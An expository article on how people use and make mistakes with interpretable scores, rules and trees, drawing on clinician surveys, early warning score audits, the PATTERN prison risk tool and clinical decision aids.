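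To test this, the researchers gave new workers extra screening questions that they could answer only if they noticed that two conditions joined by "and" ruled each other out. The correlation vanished for cities (−0.03) and fell to 0.28 for mushrooms. But the share of workers who failed the screening rose from 11% to 31% for cities and from 13% to 44% for mushrooms. Either the stricter selection or a better grasp of "and" could explain the change equally well.

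The analogy with Linda is also loose, because an extra condition can make a rule more reliable, even though it can never make a description more probable. For example, the apnea score doesn't predict apnea for every man, but it does for every man of 60 or over. So preferring the longer of two rules is not a mistake in itself.

In another experiment, workers saw how many films each rule covered and how often it was right. One rule predicted that English-language films would have bad ratings, and was right for 518 of 995 films (52%). Another added the condition that the film came out in 2010, and was right for 29 of 55 (53%). Workers tended to prefer rules with higher percentages (a correlation of 0.24), but their preferences showed no clear relation to the number of films. The margin of error is about 3 percentage points for the first rule and 13 for the second, so a one-point difference is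 too small to show which is more accurate. Readers of a rule list could just as easily overlook the number of cases behind a percentage. In Wang and Rudin's list for breast masses, the 69.2% risk under rule 3 comes from only 39 patients and has a margin of error of about 14 points.

Rules also seemed more plausible when their most relevant condition had a high relevance rating from other workers. This held for cities, films and mushrooms, but not for traffic deaths. One highly relevant condition may be enough to make a rule seem plausible, which could help explain the preference for longer rules, since they have more chances to include one. The researchers also estimated how well known the conditions were, using links between Wikipedia articles, but found no significant effect.

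The participants were crowd workers who judged single rules without having to apply them. The experiments cast doubt on the idea that people find short rules more convincing, but not on the evidence that short rules are quicker to use.

### What clinicians asked for in a clock-drawing score

Clinicians who help build a model can say beforehand what they need. The sleep physicians at Massachusetts General Hospital wanted at most five inputs, but others have accepted more. In *Interpretable Machine Learning Models for the Digital Clock Drawing Test*, Souillard-Mandar, Davis and colleagues (2016) built scores for a test in which a person draws a clock showing ten past eleven and then copies one. Mistakes in the drawings can be a sign of dementia or other conditions.

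Under the clinicians' guidelines, a model should be small, need only a few simple operations, and let its user understand and explain the reasons for a prediction. It should also favour features that a clinician can check by eye, such as a missing number. The manual scores already in use had 8 to 15 rules on average, with one or two features per rule, so the researchers aimed for fewer than 20 features. In practice they set a limit of 10.

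They fitted the scores with SLIM and added a second penalty to its usual one for each feature:

C₁ × (sum of the difficulty ratings of the features used)

The method treats a feature as more difficult, and penalizes it more, the more layers of other features it builds on. The total time for both clocks, for example, builds on the time for each clock, so it has a higher penalty than either. If two features predict about equally well, the method picks the simpler one.

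One of the resulting scores predicts memory impairment if the total is below 10:

| Feature | Points |
|---|---|
| **Clock drawn on request** | |
| Every digit appears once, in the right order | 5 |
| Hour hand present | 5 |
| Digits other than 12, 3, 6 and 9 in the correct eighth of the clock | 1 |
| Crossed-out digits | −3 |
| Two hands not present | −1 |
| Drawing took over 60 seconds | −1 |
| Minute hand points to the 10 | −6 |
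| **Copied clock** | |
| Digits other than 12, 3, 6 and 9 in the correct eighth of the clock | 4 |
| Repeated numbers | −3 |

A perfect pair of clocks gets 15 points. If the only mistake is a minute hand pointing to the 10 instead of the 2, the total falls to 9, which predicts impairment.

The score has an AUC of 0.78, compared with 0.73 for the best of the existing manual scores, which the researchers had turned into computer programs. The best model with no limit on size or features reached 0.93, so meeting the clinicians' requirements made the score considerably less accurate.

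Souillard-Mandar and colleagues describe their scores as just as interpretable as the manual ones, but they base this on the form of the scores and report no test with clinicians. The limit of 20 features also reflects what clinicians were used to, which may be more or less than they can work through reliably. The new scores do rely less on subjective judgment, an advantage that counting rows doesn't measure. One widely used manual score includes the criterion "slight errors in the placement of the hands", and two clinicians could easily disagree about what counts as slight.

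### Recent surveys of clinicians

Surveys from 2025 and 2026 mostly concern explanations of models that run on a computer, so they are only indirect evidence about models worked by hand. Three of them included a display of contributions, which lists how much each input raised or lowered one patient's prediction. This resembles the points column of a score, but it usually measures each input against an average or typical patient. For example, if hypertension adds 4 points to an apnea score and half of the clinic's patients have it, SHAP, the most common method, would show a contribution of 2 points for a patient with hypertension and −2 for a patient without it.

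Clinicians preferred contributions in all three surveys. In the largest, *How Best to Explain Machine Learning Models to Clinicians* (Brown, Oguss and colleagues, 2026), 39 nurses and physicians saw three kinds of explanation for a neural network that predicts whether a patient will soon die or need intensive care. After each case, they rated how well they understood the explanation, from −2 to 2. Contributions averaged 0.88, counterfactuals (changes that would lower the predicted risk) 0.67, and if-then rules 0.66. When the clinicians rated each type in general at the end, rules scored almost as high as contributions (0.82 against 0.85).

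The comparison slightly favoured the contributions display, because it showed 5.6 features on average and the other two showed 3.8. The clinicians also had to name the five most important features in each case, and only that display always showed at least five.

In *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?* (Bergomi, Nicora and colleagues, 2025), ten doctors preferred SHAP overall to decision trees and Bayesian networks (diagrams of how inputs depend on one another). The 15 German cardiovascular professionals interviewed for *Prescribing a dose of transparency* (Haas, Högemann and Thomas, 2026) also liked SHAP best and found short if-then rules too superficial.

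In Brown and colleagues' survey, however, 32 of the 38 clinicians who answered preferred a short list of the most important conditions to the full rule. These answers are compatible, since a busy clinician may want fewer conditions on the screen and still find a very short rule unconvincing.

In a fourth study, which had no display of contributions, trees shown as yes/no flowcharts were the favourite. Seelam, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Centered design requirements for clinical decision support in cardiac surgery perfusion*, got feedback from four perfusionists, who run the heart-lung machine during surgery, on the flowcharts, tables of probabilities and counterfactuals.

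The clinicians' preference for contributions is compatible with Slack and colleagues' finding that people run trees more accurately than weighted sums, because the computer had already done the sums for them. They only had to see which inputs mattered, and people in the experiment by Bell and colleagues did that better with a linear formula than with a tree. The clinicians in the four studies were not asked to choose between a point score and a tree that they would have to work themselves, and nobody seems to have put that question to judges or analysts.

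### Why ratings and performance can differ

People may rate a format highly because they are used to it. In Bergomi and colleagues' survey, specialists in infectious diseases chose SHAP 72% of the time. Emergency doctors chose SHAP 44% of the time and trees 36%. One emergency doctor, who thought aloud during the survey, liked the trees because they matched the flowcharts emergency doctors already have in their heads. Yet this doctor spent an average of over 30 seconds on each tree and 17 seconds on each SHAP display.

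Users' ratings also depend on whether the model fits what they know about the world. The apnea sheet subtracts 6 points for being female, which makes sense to a doctor who knows that apnea is more common in men. If it added 6 points instead, the sum would be just as easy, but the doctor would probably reject the sheet, and with good reason. A test of arithmetic would not reveal this problem. Experiments that label the inputs with letters or describe imaginary aliens are designed to exclude this kind of judgement.

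Users' ratings also don't always match how well they can use a model. Participants in Piltaver and colleagues' study rated trees with more leaves as harder to understand, but classified animals just as accurately with them as with smaller trees.

People's confidence sometimes matches how well they perform. In *An empirical evaluation of the comprehensibility of decision table, tree and rule*, people were most confident with decision tables and also did best with them. But an explanation can seem clear even when the prediction is wrong. Bergomi and colleagues chose cases so that half of the predictions were wrong, and the doctors still agreed with 86% of them all. Even if the doctors accepted every correct prediction, they accepted at least 72% of the wrong ones.

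The explanations may not have caused this. The wrong predictions probably concerned borderline patients, and no group of doctors saw the predictions without explanations. Each doctor also saw all three formats before answering, so the survey can't show whether the format they liked best misled them most. Bergomi and colleagues suggest that future studies record each doctor's decision before and after every explanation.

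## Errors when scores and rules are worked by hand in practice

For years, nurses in many hospitals have scored patients on paper several times a day, and the charts show the measurements, points and totals. Researchers can recalculate the totals to see how often trained people got them right during ordinary work. Prison staff have left similar records.

### How an early warning score works

An early warning score gives points for vital signs outside the normal range, and a high total tells staff to call for help. The first dates from 1997. British hospitals now use the National Early Warning Score 2 (NEWS2). These are three of its rows, as they appear in *The Scope of Nurses' Assessment of Deteriorating Patients in Coronary Care Units*:

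| Measurement | 3 points (low) | 2 points (low) | 1 point (low) | 0 points | 2 points (high) | 3 points (high) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breaths per minute | 8 or fewer | | 9–11 | 12–20 | 21–24 | 25 or more |
| Oxygen saturation | 91% or less | 92–93% | 94–95% | 96% or more | | |
| Systolic blood pressure | 90 or less | 91–100 | 101–110 | 111–219 | | 220 or more |

A patient with 22 breaths a minute, a saturation of 94% and a blood pressure of 105 gets 2 + 1 + 1 = 4 points from these rows. Being on oxygen adds 2 more. Some patients need a different saturation row, on which 88–92% is normal, so a saturation of 90% gets them 0 points instead of 3.

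The nurse therefore has to take the measurements, find the right band for each one, and add up the points, and any of these steps can go wrong.

### Wrong points and wrong sums

Edwards, McKay and Van Leuvan (2010), in *Modified Early Warning Scores*, checked 9,672 totals that nurses had recorded for 315 patients on four wards. A computer recalculated each total from the same vital signs, and 36% of the nurses' totals were wrong. In 70% of the wrong totals, the nurse had added correctly but given at least one vital sign the wrong points. In 20%, the points were right but the sum was wrong. The other 10% had both kinds of mistake.

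Of the wrong totals, 86% were too low. A patient whose signs are all normal has 0 points, the minimum, so these mistakes must have affected patients with at least one abnormal sign, who are the patients the score is meant for.

Clifton, Clifton and colleagues (2015), in *‘Errors’ and omissions in paper-based early warning scores*, studied 16,795 sets of observations from 200 patients on a surgical ward in Oxford. The ward's score used five vital signs and required an alert if any sign scored 3 points or the total reached 4. Of the 13,079 sets with all five measurements and all the points filled in, 16.9% contained a mistake.

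Of the 2,212 sets in which Clifton and colleagues found a mistake, 2,114 had wrong points for at least one sign. In the other 98, all the points were right and only the addition was wrong. Clifton and colleagues write that mistakes in the points and in the sums were equally common, but that is because they counted a total as wrong whenever it differed from the fully correct one. A single wrong entry therefore usually made the total wrong too, even if the nurse added correctly.

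Small whole numbers seem to make the addition easy, at least on the Oxford ward. Comparing measurements with thresholds was harder, and a tree or rule list for the same vital signs would also require it. A tree might need fewer comparisons, because not every path has to use every sign.

### Missed alerts

In 81% of the complete sets with a mistake in the Oxford charts, the staff's score was still on the correct side of the cut-off for raising an alert, because most patients were well below it. Mistakes changed the result more often for sick patients. Of the 994 complete sets that should have led to an alert, 455 contained a mistake, and 298 of these had a score too low to trigger the alert.

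With incomplete sets included, staff missed 515 of 1,554 alerts, or 33%. They also recorded 234 alerts that the measurements didn't justify. Yet in 95.5% of all sets they were right about whether an alert was needed, so a hospital that looked only at this figure would think its scoring was excellent.

Expectation may explain some of the misses, since someone who has just seen a row of zeros may be too ready to write another. More than half of the complete sets belonged to a run of at least three totals of zero, and only 3% of the sets in these runs had a mistake, compared with 35% of all other complete sets. Mistakes were most common in the first set after a run of zeros, at 55%, about twice the rate after a run of higher totals (28%). Clifton and colleagues suggest that an electronic chart could hide the earlier readings until the nurse has entered the new ones. They found no increase in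 mistakes at night, although fewer staff were on duty.

Clifton and colleagues also argue that some of the mistakes reflected good judgement. After a missed alert, the patient's next readings needed no alert 73% of the time, compared with 46% after a correct alert. After a false alert, the next readings did need an alert 15% of the time, compared with 4% after a correct score with no alert. They infer that nurses noticed changes before they showed up in the score, and suggest giving points for a clinician's concern, which the ward's chart included as an option but did not score.

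This may be true, but borderline cases could produce the same pattern. A small mistake can hide an alert if the true total is 4, but not if it is 9, and a patient with 4 points is more likely to fall below the cut-off by the next reading. Clifton and colleagues compared patients by whether they needed an alert and did not match them on their true totals. Nearly half of the correct alerts were also followed by a normal reading, so a later normal reading doesn't prove that an alert was unnecessary.

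### Missing measurements

About 15% of the Oxford sets lacked at least one vital sign, most often temperature. Another 7% had all the measurements but were missing some of the points. Only 65.5% of the sets were complete and had the right total. Clifton and colleagues compare this with 54.4% in a 2006 study by Smith and Oakey, where more than 20% of the totals were wrong. That study covered the introduction of a score during an outbreak of Legionnaires' disease, and the score required only four vital signs.

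Incomplete sets were about twice as likely as complete ones to contain readings that called for an alert (15.1% against 7.6%), and staff missed a larger share of the alerts in incomplete sets (39% against 30%). The true number of missed alerts may be higher, because the unrecorded measurements could have added points to the score.

### Classrooms and other wards

People make mistakes even without the pressure of work. In *Calculating early warning scores* (Prytherch, Smith and colleagues, 2006), people worked out scores in a classroom, where they could copy the vital signs from a list. With pen and paper, 24 of 84 scores (29%) were wrong or missing, and 12 pointed to the wrong clinical action. With a handheld computer, the figures fell to 8 and 4. People were also faster with the computer, averaging 43 seconds instead of 68.

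Conditions on the ward may increase scoring errors. *Improving accuracy and efficiency of early warning scores in acute care* (2009) describes a similar exercise in which 26 nurses scored ten written cases, first on paper and then with a handheld computer. According to Clifton and colleagues, the nurses made more mistakes on the ward than in the classroom, even with the computer.

Studies of other versions of the score also found frequent mistakes. The review *Performance of the Afferent Limb of Rapid Response Systems* cites a study by Kolic and colleagues in which staff miscalculated the original NEWS for 18.9% of patients, more often when the score was high. It also cites a simulation in which only 11% of trained nurses got an early warning score right, though 53% of trained nurses measured the patient's breathing rate, compared with 25% of untrained nurses. The training may have helped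 nurses notice what to measure, even though few got the score right.

These rates are hard to compare. Some studies count wrong totals, while others count patients or include blanks. A ward full of healthy patients will also have fewer mistakes, because healthy patients score mostly zeros, which are easy to get right. But none of these rates supports the assumption that trained people nearly always get a simple score right.

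### A prison score on paper

American prison staff had similar trouble with a larger score. The First Step Act of 2018 required the Federal Bureau of Prisons to assess each prisoner's risk of reoffending. The Bureau does this with PATTERN, the Prisoner Assessment Tool Targeting Estimated Risk and Needs. It has four scoring systems, which separately predict any reoffending and violent reoffending for men and for women.

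The Bureau began using PATTERN in January 2020, and staff filled in the forms by hand. That version had 15 items, including age, criminal history, disciplinary reports and courses completed. Each prisoner got a total on each of two scales, and each total corresponded to a minimum, low, medium or high risk level. The higher level became the prisoner's overall risk level.

The points could be large. The National Institute of Justice's *2020 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2021) explains that the tool's developers multiplied regression coefficients to get whole numbers. In the first version for men, a coefficient of 0.07 for age became 0, 7, 14, 21, 28 or 35 points, depending on the age group.

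The Bureau's researchers later used a computer program to score everyone in custody on 28 November 2020 from administrative records. The program gave more than 20% of the prisoners a different risk level from the one staff had recorded. The National Institute of Justice's *2021 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2021) reports that outside consultants got the same result.

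Staff had entered only the final level in the computer, so the researchers collected a sample of paper forms to find out what had gone wrong. Discrepancies were more common on complex items such as disciplinary reports and courses. To score disciplinary reports, staff had to count only those from the last 120 months and work out how long ago the latest one was. But discrepancies also occurred on simple items, such as whether the prisoner had been convicted of a sex offence.

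The computer may not always have been right, and the Bureau later changed some of the program's data sources. Even so, a prisoner's level shouldn't depend on who or what does the scoring. Prisoners at minimum or low risk can earn more time off their sentences than those at medium or high risk.

Some prisoners could get the wrong level even if staff followed the form correctly. The consultants found misprints in the published points for three items and in one set of cut-offs. On the scale for violent reoffending by women, for example, criminal history could add as many as 20 points when the maximum should have been 10. The Bureau corrected the forms and reassessed the 1,745 people whose levels the misprints had changed. They were less than 2% of the people in custody, so misprints can't account for most of the discrepancies.

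### A machine-learned score for seizures

2HELPS2B, a much smaller score, estimates the risk of seizures in hospital patients. Its developers built it with RiskSLIM, which searches for the best small whole-number risk score. As with CHADS2, the name helps people remember the items. One item is whether the patient has had a seizure before, and the other five are patterns in an electroencephalogram (EEG), a recording of the brain's electrical activity. Brief rhythmic discharges, the "2B" in the name, add 2 points, and each other item adds 1.

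The review *Adult Critical Care Electroencephalography Monitoring for Seizures* notes that most seizures in intensive care cause no convulsions. Doctors therefore need an EEG to detect them. Continuous monitoring takes equipment and trained staff that some hospitals lack. A score based on the first part of the recording can help doctors decide how long to continue monitoring.

*Predicting Seizure Risk from Routine Electroencephalographs in Medical Intensive Care Units* applies the 2HELPS2B score to routine EEGs and cites several studies that validated it in critically ill patients and people with acute brain injuries. Researchers are also extending the score to other outcomes. *Association of the 2HELPS2B Score With Impaired Recovery of Consciousness*, a study at several hospitals, relates it to whether patients regain consciousness and whether they die in hospital.

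Validation tests how well the total predicts an outcome, not how often doctors at the bedside get the total right. Adding up at most 7 points should be easy for them, but recognising the EEG patterns takes training, and two readers may disagree. The score uses standard terms from the American Clinical Neurophysiology Society, which should reduce disagreement. Burgess's parole table had no comparable standard for distinguishing its categories "hobo" and "ne'er-do-well".

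### A chart and a tree for chest pain

Fewer records show how well people follow decision trees, perhaps because a person can follow one without writing down the steps. One well-known tree is for patients with chest pain, but the original trial did not test it.

*The power of simplicity* tells the story of a Michigan hospital where doctors sent about 90% of these patients to the coronary care unit, although only about 25% needed to go there. Researchers gave the doctors the Heart Disease Predictive Instrument, a chart of some 50 probabilities with a pocket calculator, but the doctors disliked it. The researchers then developed and introduced a simple tree to replace it:

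If the electrocardiogram (ECG) shows a certain change in the ST segment, the patient goes to the coronary care unit. If it doesn't, and chest pain is not the main complaint, the patient goes to an ordinary bed. If chest pain is the main complaint, the patient goes to the coronary care unit if any of several other risk factors is present, and to an ordinary bed otherwise.

*What alters physicians' decisions to admit to the coronary care unit?* (Green and Mehr, 1997) reports a trial in which doctors in training had the chart on pocket-sized cards in alternate weeks for a year. The card worked as a decision table, so the doctors didn't need a calculator. They checked seven yes/no findings and read off one of 54 printed probabilities. For a patient whose main complaint was chest pain, the probability of acute heart disease ranged from 19% to 90%, depending on the ECG and the medical history.

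The cards made no measurable difference to how often doctors used the coronary care unit, although the trial had only 89 patients and could have missed a modest effect. But the odds that doctors would send a patient to the unit had already fallen to about a sixth of their previous level at least six months before the trial, after Green described the instrument at a departmental conference. By the time of the trial, the doctors' decisions were as accurate as the instrument's best possible performance, with or without a card.

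Green and Mehr suggest that the doctors had learned which findings to focus on. An editorial on the trial, *Making Decisions About Admitting Patients to Coronary Care Units* (Hagen, 1997), also credits months of informal feedback. If either is right, the doctors benefited from knowing which inputs mattered without calculating a probability. The evidence comes from comparing the same hospital at different times, so other changes could have contributed.

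No group in the trial used the tree, so the results can't show that doctors do better with a tree than with a chart. Hagen mentions another chest pain tool, the Goldman protocol, whose developers used recursive partitioning, a way of building trees. A study of its use found no significant change in admissions.

Rescuers use something close to a rule list when they sort casualties with START (simple triage and rapid treatment). Anyone who can walk goes into the minor group. Of the rest, a person who doesn't breathe even after a rescuer opens the airway counts as dead. Otherwise, a person needs immediate treatment if they start breathing only after the airway is open, take more than 30 breaths a minute, have poor circulation or can't follow simple commands. Everyone else can wait for treatment.

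The order of the questions matters here too. A casualty who can walk but takes 35 breaths a minute belongs in the minor group, and a rescuer who checked breathing first would choose the wrong group. If the casualty's tag shows only the final group, nobody can later tell which question caused the mistake. The Bureau of Prisons had the same problem when it kept only the risk level.

Records like these can't be used to rank the forms, because the tasks were too different. Nurses were scoring vital signs, prison staff were searching through files, and doctors were choosing a bed for a patient.

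### When a computer does the sums

Computers now do much of this work. Gerry (2020) describes electronic systems as a common way to run early warning scores, and the Bureau of Prisons fully automated PATTERN in August 2021. In *Audit on Monitoring of National Early Warning Scores 2 (NEWS2)*, Javaid, Brace and Lee (2024) reviewed 39 charts on two wards for older patients in Stoke-on-Trent and found gaps. The trust then increased electronic recording, according to *Re-Audit of the Monitoring of National Early Warning Scores 2 (NEWS2)* (Javaid, Brace and colleagues, 2026). Because phones and electronic records can do the sums, a person's ability to do them may no longer seem important.

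For routine scoring, that objection is largely right. *Improving Accuracy and Timeliness of Nursing Documentation of Pediatric Early Warning Scores* describes a hospital that added a calculator for these scores to its electronic records. Accuracy rose from 71% (1,411 charts) to 100% (998 charts), and the typical delay before nurses charted a score fell from 54 minutes to 20. The Bureau of Prisons found that automation made PATTERN scores more reliable and reduced the work for staff.

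But a calculator can't correct a wrong measurement. The 100% means that the scores matched the vital signs in the charts, so it would be the same if a nurse had guessed a breathing rate. In the classroom comparison by Prytherch and colleagues, 10% of the scores were still wrong or missing with the handheld computer. *AutoPEWS*, a paper about another automated score for children, notes that late charting can also delay the calculation of a score.

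Sometimes a machine can provide the input as well. One item in the Heart Disease Predictive Instrument was "straightening" of the ST segment, which doctors had to judge by eye. Hagen explains that the instrument's developers later revised the ECG criteria and built the instrument into the ECG machine. Someone still has to ask the patient whether chest pain is the main complaint.

Automation also applies any fault in the model to everyone. The data used to develop PATTERN contained several errors. For example, its developers had mistakenly counted each day of work in prison industries as a separate work programme. When the consultants corrected the data and fitted the model again, 37 of the 60 weights changed. Even with correct arithmetic, the old weights would have given about one prisoner in ten the wrong risk level.

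Automation did not solve PATTERN's problems with race either. The National Institute of Justice's *2023 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2024) found that the tool still predicted reoffending fairly well overall, with an AUC between 0.745 and 0.776. But the scales for any reoffending overestimated the risk for Black, Hispanic and Asian prisoners relative to white prisoners. The earlier versions had the same problem, so automatic scoring did not cause it.

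People can check and contest a score that they can work out by hand, even if a computer normally calculates it. On the current PATTERN scale for any reoffending by men, totals from 6 to 39 are low risk and those from 40 to 54 are medium. A man with 41 points who finds a mistake in his record can work out whether correcting it would bring him down to low risk. If it would, his risk of violent reoffending is also low enough, and his level doesn't rise over two assessments, he can earn five extra days of credit for every 30 days of successful participation in programmes. He needs to see his points for each item, as well as his final level, to check this.

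Hand scoring also works when the computers are down or a ward has none, and people can get better at it. In *Implementation of a pediatric early warning score tool*, nurses on a children's cancer ward in Palestine got regular feedback on their scoring in 2019. The first two audits that measured accuracy found 82% and 67% of scores correct. The next four found 89% to 100% correct, although each audit covered fewer than 80 sets of vital signs.
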